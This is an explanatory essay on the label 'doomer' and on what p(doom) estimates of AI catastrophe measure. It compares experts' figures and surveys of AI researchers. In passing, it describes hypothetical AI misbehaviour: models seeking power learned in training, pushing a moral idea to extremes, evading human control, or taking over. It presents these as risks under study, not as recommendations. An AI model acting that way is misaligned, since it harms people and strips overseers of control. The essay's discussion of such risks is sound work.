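Shapira and Stewart accuse Amodei of setting up a straw man by defining doomerism as belief in inevitable doom. They say he doesn't name the people he means, so nobody can answer him. They also say he must know the real position because he discussed it with Yudkowsky and others at MIRI years ago. Stewart thinks the important question is whether the risk is high enough that people should change course, perhaps by pausing.

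The accusation is only partly fair. Amodei repeatedly uses the word "inevitable", but he also answers a more careful version of the argument, in which a model learns during training that power helps with many tasks and then seeks it in the real world. He replies that real models pick up a range of humanlike personalities from their training text rather than single-mindedly pursuing one goal, and that neat theories about what training will produce have often been wrong.

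From this he concludes that misalignment is not "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". This puts him at odds with Yudkowsky, who does claim that theory alone makes misalignment probable. But Amodei accepts that something could go badly wrong in a less predictable way. A model might, for example, take an idea about morality to an extreme, or behave as though it were in a video game that it has to win. So he fits the definition about costly prevention but not the one about certainty. Since his September essay, he arguably fits the policy definition as well.

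His claim that doomerism is self-fulfilling raises a separate issue. Stewart grants that telling people nothing can be done would be counterproductive, because they would then do nothing, but he denies that anyone in his circle says this. He also points out that alignment is a technical problem, which "doesn't get solved by believing that it's solved". This answers a crude version of the charge but doesn't entirely answer a more modest one, that a figure like 99.5 percent may discourage listeners whatever the speaker wants them to do. Neither side offers evidence on how listeners react.

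### Other ways in which the definitions come apart

A person can want AI stopped without thinking that catastrophe is likely. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose own estimate is extreme, write that if the best a reader can do is call it fifty-fifty, that is "way more than sufficient" to justify an aggressive international response. People with much lower estimates than theirs can therefore support their policy.

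Someone could also be a doomer in the sense of expecting a catastrophe, yet oppose the policy that doomers support. Landau-Taylor argues that if activists convince the US government that AI holds the key to the future, the government will develop the technology for military purposes instead of regulating it to a halt. He doubts that superintelligence is coming soon, but someone who did expect a catastrophe could accept his argument and conclude that campaigning for restrictions makes things worse.

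A few people expect AI to replace humanity and are glad about it. One commenter on the forum post *What's in a name?* observes that they count as AI optimists. They might put the chance of human extinction as high as Yudkowsky does, but they would not want to slow AI development at all.

Real fatalists don't meet the mildest definition, which requires believing that costly prevention is justified, because they think nothing can prevent the catastrophe. The definitions therefore don't form a scale on which each is a stronger version of the one before.

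### Safety researchers, pessimists and ethics critics

Working as an AI safety researcher doesn't require any particular p(doom). Someone at one percent could spend a career on alignment, because reducing even a small chance of extinction would be valuable. Shapira makes podcasts, and Stewart was a maths teacher before he went to work on AI risk, yet both are far more pessimistic than many people who do technical safety research. Doomers and safety researchers still overlap enough to cause confusion, and Obsolete notes that many people called doomers would rather describe themselves as advocates for AI safety.

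"AI pessimist" is broader than "doomer" under any of the four definitions. It could cover an illustrator who expects to lose her work to image generators, or an investor who thinks the technology will never earn back its costs. People occasionally use "doomer" just as broadly. AISafety.info reports that it has been applied to the view that AI will leave artists unemployed, and even to the view that AI will never become very capable, which would give someone little reason to worry about extinction.

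Many alleged doomers are also not especially pessimistic. Yudkowsky and Soares consider themselves more enthusiastic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and somewhat less worried about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. They regard superintelligence as an exception because other technologies don't think for themselves or plot to escape. They are quite unlike the oil doomers, who doubted that any technology would arrive in time.

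The same number can also sound hopeful or gloomy depending on who gives it. *What is "p(doom)"?* reports that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist when an interviewer asked for her p(doom). Asked whether that meant zero, she said it was more like 15 percent.

Outsiders most often confuse doomers with AI ethics critics, many of whom would hate the comparison. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Both are deeply pessimistic about what AI companies are doing, but they reject the argument that AI may wipe out humanity and are among the harshest critics of the people who make that argument.

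According to Obsolete, people associated with AI ethics tend to think that companies and their admirers have overstated the speed of AI progress, and many dismiss AGI as science fiction or a scam. Doomers and accelerationists agree that AI is about to become extremely powerful. Ethics critics usually think that both groups have believed the companies' marketing.

The groups do overlap on policy, because ethics critics generally favour regulation too. A policy definition that covered anybody who wants AI companies restrained would make Gebru and Bender doomers, which is a good reason to use a stricter one. The stricter definition would have to be limited to people who want restraint because they fear an existential catastrophe.

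### The case against the word

Most people called doomers didn't choose the word. Landau-Taylor writes that their opponents coined "AI Doomers" and that many of the people it refers to find it somewhat offensive. He cites no first use, so this origin is hard to check, but it fits how people have used the word since. Shapira says that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI "really hate" the term and consider it a weapon against them. It also sounds like "boomer", which was already an insult by the time of the AI debate.

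An insulting label makes it easy to dismiss an argument without hearing it. If "doomer" means someone with a gloomy temperament or a quasi-religious outlook, nobody has to ask whether current training methods can control a superintelligence. An unflattering name for one side can also make the speaker look moderate by comparison. thezvi complains that Amodei presents himself in his January essay as the reasonable man between two extremes.

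The objection about identity would apply even to a polite label. A p(doom) is supposed to be a judgment that changes with the evidence, but calling someone a "doomer" treats that judgment as part of who they are. The programmer and investor Paul Graham argued in a 2009 essay that people can't have a fruitful argument about something that has become part of their identity, which he thought was why discussions of politics and religion go so badly. A self-declared doomer who drops from 60 percent to 30 after reading a good paper on alignment may lose her place in a group of friends, and a critic whose estimate rises may have to accept a label he used to mock.

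Some evidence suggests that this already happens with the numbers themselves. *What is "p(doom)"?* relays an argument by someone named King that professing a high figure signals membership in a particular social group. People in that group have admitted that they reacted with surprise when a friend named an unexpected number, and realised afterwards that this put pressure on the friend.

The remaining complaint is that the word suggests resignation. "Doom" can mean ruin or a fate that nobody escapes, and a listener who knows "doomer" from climate arguments will probably hear the second meaning. Stewart finds this frustrating because he spends his working life trying to prevent the outcome he supposedly considers inevitable. Readers who think doomers have given up also have no reason to look at what they propose.

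The objection about resignation is the strongest of these, because it concerns a factual mistake that the word encourages. The objection about identity is weaker. People sort themselves into sides on social media whatever the sides are called, and a polite name might not slow this much. The same objection would also apply equally to "environmentalist" or "pacifist", which people use without much trouble.

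### The case for the word

The obvious advantage of "doomer" is that it is short. "Person who assigns a high probability to an existential catastrophe caused by AI" is too long for a headline and awkward in a social media post. Stewart avoids the word himself, but he calls fighting the label "kind of a hopeless battle" and sympathises with journalists who have to refer quickly to a group that most readers have never heard of.

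Landau-Taylor defends using the word on similar grounds. He says he regrets being rude, but that "AI Doomers" is the only widely understood name for the group. This is a serious point, because a group that spends large sums lobbying governments can't expect the public to discuss it without a name, and its critics will choose one if the group can't agree on its own.

Insults also sometimes stop being offensive. Hardly anyone in the rationalist community minds the abbreviation "rats". Some AI safety organisations in Berkeley have used "doomer" internally, without meaning to offend, as a convenient term for a recognisable set of views. Shapira named his podcast Doom Debates and opens interviews with a jingle about p(doom). Landau-Taylor says others have adopted the label only because they couldn't find a better one.

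Shapira thinks the word can work with the general public too, because the average person doesn't find the idea behind it crazy. He says that when he suggests to people without a technical background that AI might go rogue and kill everybody, about three quarters of them nod along. But these are reactions to the claim, not the word, and they come from conversations he happened to have. Somebody could find the danger believable and still not want to listen to a person introduced as a doomer.

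The reclaiming argument has a similar weakness. Reclaiming a word works best when most of the group joins in, and Yudkowsky, the group's most famous member, refuses. Shapira calling himself a doomer gives other people permission to use the word for him, but not for Yudkowsky, and still less for Amodei, who uses it for people he disagrees with.

### Why no substitute has settled

According to Landau-Taylor, most of the people now called doomers first called themselves advocates of "AI safety". People with smaller worries, such as biased algorithms or chatbots that spread misinformation, then began to use the same phrase. The group switched to "AI alignment", and the same thing happened again. He believes that outsiders took the names to borrow the group's intellectual authority. They may also have used "safety" simply because it is an ordinary word, and anyone who wants AI to be safe has a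 fair claim to it.

Yudkowsky then coined "AI notkilleveryoneism", which clearly refers to preventing AI from killing everyone rather than to problems such as biased hiring software. It didn't catch on, even among the people it was meant for. It is hard to say aloud, sounds like a joke, and would be awkward in a civil servant's job title.

"AI pessimist" is easier to say, but it describes Gebru and Bender at least as well as it describes Yudkowsky. A commenter on *What's in a name?* also points out that he could call himself an AI optimist, because he thinks a treaty to prevent superintelligence is quite achievable. He shares the pessimists' view of what superintelligence would do and differs only about whether people can avoid building it. The same commenter mentions that Nevin Freeman looked for an alternative to "doomer" and ended up with "AI prepper", which he doesn't think is great.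 Preppers prepare to survive a disaster, which makes little sense if the disaster is human extinction. "MIRI-style pessimist" is more exact, but only for readers who know what MIRI is.

The most careful proposal comes from Rob Bensinger, who replaced the single label with bands of probability. AISafety.info lists them as follows:

| Term | p(doom) |
|---|---|
| AGI risk fractionalist | below 2% |
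| AGI-wary | about 2–20% |
| AGI-alarmed | about 20–80% |
| AGI-grim | above 80% |

Bensinger also suggested separate terms, "AGI variabilists" and "AGI eventualists", for people with different preferences about whether and when to build AGI. This fixes a fault in "doomer", which uses one word for both a forecast and a policy view. Yudkowsky would be called AGI-grim, and his support for a halt would be described separately.

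The bands also have problems. A writer can't place someone in a band without knowing their estimate, and many people in the debate have never given one. The "alarmed" band is so wide that it includes both people who think humanity will probably survive and people who think it probably won't. An estimate of 20% falls exactly on the boundary between two bands. The terms also need some explaining, so they save a journalist very little time.

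According to AISafety.info, no alternative to "doomer" has gained traction. This is probably because the people who would have to adopt a new name have little reason to. Critics are content with the current one, and journalists use the word their readers recognise. The people it describes disagree about how likely catastrophe is and what to do about it, so they would struggle to choose a name even if everyone else promised to use it. A new word might also soon become an insult, because people who dislike the group would use it the same way.

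The other side has no settled name either. Some of its members call themselves accelerationists, but that doesn't suit someone who just thinks the risk is small. The same commenter prefers "AI risk skeptics" for such people, which is clear enough. "Deniers" has also come up, by analogy with climate change, but the evidence about AI is much thinner than the evidence about the climate, and few of those it describes would accept the word.

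"Doomer" leaves the reader to guess which of the four meanings applies. A writer can avoid this by saying what the person thinks, such as "puts the chance of extinction above half" or "wants an international ban on superintelligence." These descriptions take only a few more words, and a reader can check them. "Doomer" is still reasonable in a quotation, or for someone like Shapira who calls himself one.

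## What a p(doom) figure measures

A description such as "puts the chance of extinction above half" is clearer than "doomer", but it still leaves out the date and the assumptions behind the estimate. A bare p(doom) figure leaves out even more. To interpret one, a reader has to know how the speaker settled five questions:

- Which event counts as doom: human extinction, an AI takeover that people might survive, or any permanently worse future?
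- What period does the estimate cover: ten years, this century, or the whole of the future?
- Does it assume that someone builds superintelligence?
- Does it allow for what people will do to prevent a catastrophe?
- Is it the speaker's own impression, or a compromise with what other people think?

A conditional estimate assumes that something else happens first, such as the arrival of superintelligence. An independent impression is what someone concludes from the arguments alone. An all-things-considered estimate is what they believe after adjusting for the views of other informed people. In conversation, people usually give a number without saying which kind of estimate it is or what it assumes.

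### One set of beliefs, five figures

In an invented example, Ana thinks there is an 80 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence this century, and a 50 percent chance that it happens this decade. If someone does build it, she sees a 20 percent chance of an AI takeover and a further 15 percent chance of a permanently bad future without one, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power forever. If AI does take over, she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that everyone dies.

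To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that AI can't cause an existential catastrophe without superintelligence, that any catastrophe follows soon after superintelligence arrives, and that the odds of catastrophe are the same whenever it arrives.

| Question | Calculation | Ana's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause human extinction this decade? | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 5% |
| Will AI cause human extinction this century? | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 8% |
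| Will AI take over this century? | 0.8 × 0.2 | 16% |
| If someone builds superintelligence, will AI take over? | 0.2 | 20% |
| If someone builds it, will anything irreversibly bad happen? | 0.2 + 0.15 | 35% |

Ana could honestly give any of these figures as her p(doom). If one newspaper printed 5 percent and another printed 35, readers would probably think she had changed her mind. She could also say "20 percent" to someone who means a 20 percent chance of extinction this century, and the two could think they agreed, even though that person considers extinction two and a half times as likely as she does.

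The table doesn't separate out the effect of precautions. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 75 percent chance that governments and companies will take strong precautions. She puts the chance of takeover at 10 percent with them and 50 percent without them. Her 20 percent is the weighted average (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5). If asked how dangerous superintelligence would be without strong precautions, she should answer 50 percent.

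She might then learn that colleagues she respects put the chance of takeover at 10 percent, while she puts it at 20. If she gives their opinion as much weight as her own, her all-things-considered estimate falls to 15 percent, even though she has heard no new argument about AI.

In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "defeatist" to give one probability instead of several that each assume a different response from society. One person may have a high p(doom) because they think the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. If most people with high figures have the second reason and listeners assume the first, the figures could discourage efforts that would have worked.

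Low figures can mislead in the same way. One LessWrong writer describes meeting people whose p(doom) is low because they are sure humanity will slow down before AI gets too dangerous. Someone who hears only their number could conclude that there is no need to slow down, the opposite of what they believe.

### Paul Christiano's three answers

Paul Christiano had much the same trouble as Ana in 2023, after an interview on the Bankless podcast. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* put his estimate at 50 percent in its headline, while Futurism's *AI Caramba* reported that he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of a takeover that killed many or most people. He had given both figures, but the 50 percent was for "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level, which is a broader event than a takeover and assumes that human-level AI arrives.

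That April he published a list of his views on "doom" on LessWrong, because people had misinterpreted his numbers from a podcast. His main estimates were:

- 22 percent for an AI takeover;
- 20 percent for the death of most humans within ten years of building powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete;
- 46 percent for humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" within those ten years.

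These events overlap, so the three figures shouldn't be added together. The 46 percent combines the 22 percent for takeover, 9 percent for mass death from other causes, such as a more destructive war, and 15 percent for other permanent failures, such as a lasting dystopia. The 20 percent for mass death combines the same 9 percent with 11 percent from takeovers. By "most humans" he meant more than half, so even the 20 percent isn't strictly an estimate of extinction.

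His figures assume that people will try to prevent a takeover. His 22 percent consists of 15 percent for takeover by AI that humans build themselves and 7 percent for takeover by AI that earlier AI builds. With no effort at prevention, he estimated that the 15 percent would rise to about 50 percent. He admitted that "no effort" was hard to define, since companies would fix some of the problems anyway to sell a good product.

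Christiano said he might answer 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after, usually without having learned anything new. He advised readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. He wrote that only the 15 percent estimate had much to do with his job, and that he wouldn't recommend deferring even to that.

The numbers were rough, but they cleared up one misunderstanding. A commenter who put the third event at 80 to 90 percent had believed Christiano's estimate was closer to 20 than to 50, and was glad to find that they weren't so far apart. Christiano and a second commenter still disagreed. The commenter thought disaster was at least 95 percent likely if attempts to govern AI failed, while Christiano would say about 50 percent if nobody tried. These conditions differ slightly, but Christiano thought the gap reflected a real disagreement about how hard it is to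 prevent a takeover.

Separate figures also show differences in the kind of disaster people expect, which a single number would hide. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has given a p(doom) of about 12 percent, of which at least 9 points, or three quarters, are for extinction by 2050. Christiano's broadest figure is almost four times as high, but less than half of it is for outcomes in which most people die.

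### Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent

When CBS asked Hinton in March 2023 for the chances of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and said they were somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent". He added only that it was "not inconceivable", as *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* (2023) records. He has given numbers many times since then, usually 10 percent or 10 to 20 percent, but for different events.

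TechSpot quotes Hinton as giving a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI systems "will take over", which he called "just a wild guess". Fortune (2026) reports the same range as his estimate for human extinction within 30 years. In September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, he used it for catastrophic harm and called it more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate. If takeover and extinction had the same probability, a takeover would almost always have to kill everyone. More likely, Hinton means something like "far from negligible" and isn't distinguishing between the events.

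He explained the range in June 2024, in a question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. He said he thought the existential risk was more than 50 percent, but didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. After taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he arrived at 10 to 20 percent. His independent impression was therefore above 50 percent, and the figure he usually gives in public is his all-things-considered estimate. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* page quotes only the statement about 50 percent, which it labels as his personal estimate, and doesn't mention that he had adjusted it.

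Hinton's lower figure better reflects what he believes overall, but the higher one is more useful for averaging the opinions of several experts, because the lower one already includes the opinions of others. For example, if three colleagues each say 5 percent and Hinton's own impression is 50 percent, the average is about 16 percent. If Hinton first lowers his answer to 15 percent to account for those colleagues' views, the average drops to 7.5 percent because their views are counted twice.

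The choice also affects whether Hinton counts as a doomer, if that means someone who thinks catastrophe is more likely than not. His own impression fits that definition, but his usual public figure doesn't. He rejects the label, according to 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), a Hungarian report on his Guardian interview. He doesn't necessarily think AI will exterminate humanity, though he thinks humanity might turn out to have been better off without it.

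On 9 September 2026 Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's Newsnight asked Hinton whether he agreed with Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had said the day before that AI was more than 10 percent likely to wipe out humanity in the next ten years. Hinton answered that nobody knew how to estimate the risk, but that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" (NDTV Profit, *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, 2026). He also said it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1 percent (NDTV, *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*).

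Calling someone else's estimate reasonable is a weaker claim than making it oneself, but these remarks still matter because the period they cover is short. A 10 percent chance spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35 percent a year, and over ten years about 1 percent a year. Someone who kept saying "10 percent" while shortening the period from 30 years to ten would have roughly tripled their estimate of the yearly risk.

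Hinton has become more worried about timing. He told Newsnight that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less, according to 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by Business Insider. But the ten-year deadline came from Derbyshire's question, and in another Guardian interview, reported in October, he went back to 10 to 20 percent over the coming decades. These answers don't show a precise trend.

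### How Yoshua Bengio reached 20 percent

In July 2023 Bengio told Australia's ABC News that he "got around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". Unlike Hinton, he gave some of the estimates behind his figure. He thought there was a 50 percent chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade. He also thought it more likely than not that AI systems, or people using them, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale.

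Multiplying those two inputs gives at least 25 percent, so something else must have brought the result down to 20. He may have allowed for an attack failing, or he may have been rounding. The catastrophe he is estimating is also broader than an AI takeover, because it includes people using AI as a weapon, and it isn't clear that everyone would have to die for it to count.

Showing the inputs lets other people replace them. Someone who now puts the chance of human-level AI by that deadline at 90 percent, and keeps Bengio's other inputs, would get 36 percent instead of 20. Bengio has since said that such AI "might be just in a few years", but he may have changed his mind about the other inputs too, so 36 percent is not his estimate.

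He has continued to warn about AI but doesn't appear to have published a newer figure. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as telling Canada's House of Commons in March that AI able to evade human control was "on the horizon". It also reports that he has compared the present course to "playing Russian roulette with humanity". He was presumably using a figure of speech, although one bullet in six chambers would be a 17 percent chance, close to his old estimate.

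### Is p(doom) too ambiguous and tribal to use?

On 1 January 2024, Isaac King argued on LessWrong that people who want to reduce the risk from AI should stop talking about p(doom). He thinks the term is ambiguous, persuades hardly anyone, and has become a sign of group membership. He called this speculation, informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter.

One reader illustrated the ambiguity with an example. Alice says her p(doom) is 90 percent, meaning that humanity will probably lose control of its future. Bob says his is 5 percent, by which he means the chance of extinction, and that building AI is worth the risk. He thinks humanity is 95 percent likely to lose control, but he accepts that in exchange for progress. Alice concludes from his number that he thinks humanity will almost certainly keep control. They agree that humanity will probably lose control and disagree about whether that is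 acceptable, but comparing numbers has kept them from noticing.

Defenders of p(doom) figures usually reply that people can specify the event and the date. "A 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone by 2050" takes only a few seconds longer to say than "10 percent". They add that "I'm worried about AI" is at least as vague as a number. That is true, but listeners can tell that "worried" is vague, while "40 percent" sounds exact even when two people mean different things by it. The vagueness objection is therefore strong only against figures given without a definition.

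King argues that most people find both explicit probabilities and the idea of AI killing everyone strange, so hearing the two together makes them reject both. He points out that campaigners against nuclear war and climate change convinced much of the world without centring their case on probabilities. He would rather tell a general audience that companies are gambling with people's lives on an unproven technology. Jacob Coxon used almost the same words when he resigned from Anthropic in 2026. His posts reached a huge audience, but Hubinger's 10 percent estimate did too.

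Describing AI risk in words instead of numbers also has problems. A commenter told King that calling AI "risky" invites the answer that every new technology is risky and people are still here. To explain why AI might be different, one soon needs some idea of how large the risk is. Another LessWrong user observed that a climate scientist and an AI researcher may both call a risk "high" when only the AI researcher thinks that everyone will probably die. Asking them for a number, even a crude one, reveals that difference.

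The objection that p(doom) encourages tribalism is harder to answer with better definitions. King thinks that trading p(doom) figures encourages outsiders to treat "doomers" as one group, which they can dismiss once any member makes a bad argument. A commenter replied that believing AI may kill everyone sets a person apart far more than using a piece of notation. King disagreed, saying that people often take sides over phrases more than over ideas. He may be right about "p(doom)", which began as forum shorthand and still sounds like it, but that is a reason to drop the phrase rather than to stop estimating the risk.

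### Can anyone estimate it reliably?

Even a carefully defined question can get an unreliable answer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made this case in a July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that existential risks are somewhat speculative, because by the time there is concrete evidence it may be too late. But they argue that governments have to set priorities and give little attention to other speculative risks, such as alien invasion. The essay's subtitle refers to speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification", meaning that putting a number on a guess makes it look like a measurement.

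Forecasters have no past human extinctions to count, so to support a p(doom) figure they would need a well-tested theory, like the physics an astronomer uses to calculate an asteroid's path. Nobody has such a theory of what happens to civilisations after they build superintelligence.

A good forecasting record is less help than it seems, because people can check a forecaster's estimates on elections against hundreds of results but can't do this for extinction. Humanity's survival through the century would be compatible with an estimate of 1 percent or 50 percent. The notes to an episode of the Tech Policy Podcast with Kapoor summarise the position as "your guess is as good as anyone's".

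Hinton told CNN that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess", as quoted by International Business Times. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has criticized Hinton's own 10 percent estimate on the same grounds, saying, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific", according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). That is fair, but it applies equally to Huang's "zero percent" for 2030, and someone who claims certainty needs better evidence than someone who admits to guessing.

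Liron Shapira answered Narayanan and Kapoor within days. In the episode notes to Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), he accuses them of misunderstanding "the basics of Bayesian epistemology". In the Bayesian view, a probability measures how strongly someone believes something, so it makes sense even for an event that can happen only once. Shapira is right that such probabilities are meaningful, but they can still be unreliable.

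A p(doom) figure combines a person's starting assumptions with the evidence they have seen since. A LessWrong writer's imaginary pessimist, Gloomer, is an example. By temperament, he starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity is doomed. He then learns of a promising alignment technique, which he considers strong evidence, worth 11 to 1, that things will turn out well. Dividing 99 by 11 leaves odds of 9 to 1, so his p(doom) is still 90 percent. An optimist who started at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, and weighed the same evidence in the same way would end at 1 to 99, or 1 percent. Both reasoned correctly, and their figures differ only because they started from different odds, so asking what changed their minds would reveal more than asking for their p(doom).

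Some philosophers have tried to make the estimate more systematic by listing the ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might prevent extremely powerful AI, or humanity might ban the research. If such AI is built, its goals might be harmless, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Doom requires all four to fail. If each has a 90 percent chance of failing once the others have failed, the chance of doom is about 66 percent. At 50 percent each, it is about 6 percent. Critics can then see which guess they disagree with, but the inputs are still guesses, and moderate changes to them can change the result tenfold.

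Shapira gave a better reply to a different critic on LessWrong. He concedes that if everyone's estimate were between 10 and 90 percent, arguing over 30 versus 70 would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his podcast guests either reject the question or give a figure outside that range, sometimes as low as 0.1 percent. An estimate of 10 percent is a hundred times as high as that. He cites a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, at over 90 percent, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, at under 0.1. Shapira found their argument about policy much clearer once they had given these figures. He thinks the question may yield only about one bit of information, as much as a yes-or-no answer, but that it's still worth asking first.

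This reply works even if every figure is badly wrong, because it treats the figures as information about the speakers. It doesn't show that a government should rely on them. If the odds implied by a careful estimate of 10 percent could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 percent to just over 50 percent. That range is too wide for a detailed cost-benefit analysis, though it does exclude a risk of practically zero.

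According to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, Hinton said in a Guardian interview reported in October 2026 that he was trying to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, not making a prediction. As a comparison, he said you wouldn't get into a car if someone told you it had a 10 percent chance of rolling over.

The comparison works for a driver who has another way to travel. A person fleeing a fire might take the car anyway, and people who expect AI to cure diseases that are killing them may see their situation that way. So how precise a p(doom) has to be depends on the decision. A government would probably fund alignment research at either 1 percent or 20 percent, so it doesn't need to settle which is right. But whether to ban superintelligence for decades, which would also postpone any cures, could depend on which figure is right.

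## What researchers and forecasters estimate

Published figures for p(doom) run from below 0.01 percent to above 99.9 percent. The table lists fifteen of them, roughly from lowest to highest, and includes the event and period each figure refers to if the person stated them. "Old" marks figures from before 2025, when AI systems were much weaker.

| Person | Estimate | Date | Event and period |
|---|---|---|---|
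| Yann LeCun, Turing Award winner | below 0.01% | April 2024 (old) | AI wiping out humanity; no period |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | 2026 | Extinction; no period |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | September 2026 | Extinction within ten years |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | 12% | August 2025 | Existential catastrophe, mostly extinction by 2050 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Turing Award winner | 10–20% | October 2026 | Varies between interviews; "coming decades" in the latest |
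| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | 20% | July 2023 (old) | A catastrophe, including one that people cause with AI |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | Things going "really, really badly"; no period |
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 5–50% | October 2026 | Depends on the definition; includes people dooming themselves with AI's help |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 46% | April 2023 (old) | Humanity ruining its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
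| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | October 2026 | Extinction if someone builds superintelligence; no period |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | September 2026 | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | 70–80% | April 2025 | Not stated |
| Max Tegmark, physicist | above 90% | April 2025 | Loss of control of the Earth if the race to AGI continues |
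| Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of MIRI | above 95% | Undated | Not stated |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% or more | 2024 (old) | Doom within 100 years |

The dates of these estimates matter because people change their minds. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety put his estimate above 80 percent in December 2023, up from about 20 percent two years earlier. Christiano's 46 percent may also be out of date, since Chivers quotes him warning in September 2026 of an irreversible loss of control soon, though he didn't give a number. LeCun's view has probably changed less. In 2024 he considered extinction by AI less likely than extinction by asteroid, and in October 2026 he still had "zero concerns" about it.

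Christiano, Irving, Williams and Tegmark all give conditional estimates. Their overall figures would probably be lower, by an amount that depends on how likely they think each condition is.

The time periods matter even more. Williams's figure is lower than Yampolskiy's but more alarming, because a 70 percent chance over three years is roughly a one in three chance each year, while 99.9 percent spread evenly over a century is less than 7 percent a year. Williams's estimate is also the least reliable, because it is second-hand. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, says only that Williams "reportedly" gave it and cites a news site.

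Online lists of p(doom) figures misreport some original statements. One list dates an estimate of 5 to 50 percent by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, to May 2025, but he gave it in a LessWrong Q&A post in May 2011. The same list puts Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, at 10 to 90 percent. In the 2022 essay it cites, he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10 percent or above 90 percent if transformative AI arrived very soon. This range shows which estimates he considered reasonable but doesn't reveal his own.

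A list of famous people also can't show what the field as a whole thinks, so averaging the table would be pointless. Such lists include LeCun and Yampolskiy largely because their views are extreme, and they leave out an engineer who tells a colleague "maybe 3 percent."

### The Palisade interviews

The figures from Nanda and Irving come from a series of video interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published in 2026 by Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit. According to SMARTmania's Czech report on the series, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Irving compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Nanda put it at at least 10 percent and called that absurdly high.

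Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative. It found people through its contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade recorded 22 interviews and had released 12 when SMARTmania reported on them. Jeffrey Ladish, the only interviewee who had worked for Anthropic, is Palisade's founder.

The interviews are still good evidence that some people inside the leading companies hold these views and will say so on camera under their own names. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her. But the series doesn't show whether Nanda's colleagues mostly agree with him, and the ten unreleased interviews could make the group look more or less worried.

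### The AI Impacts surveys

The best evidence of ordinary AI researchers' views comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that asked them almost identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents and was the largest of its kind at the time.

For that round the group wrote individually to around 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the method, project leader Katja Grace says the invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The group paid participants and sent many reminders. About 15 percent of those it contacted took the survey.

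In the best-known question, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very high answers.

People also cite a mean of 14.4 percent for 2023. It comes from a version of the question that asked only about the next 100 years, which AI Impacts gave to about a quarter of the respondents. The median for that version was also 5 percent.

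AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, gives the details. The group sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent. It removed replies from people invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580. The median answer to the main question had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent.

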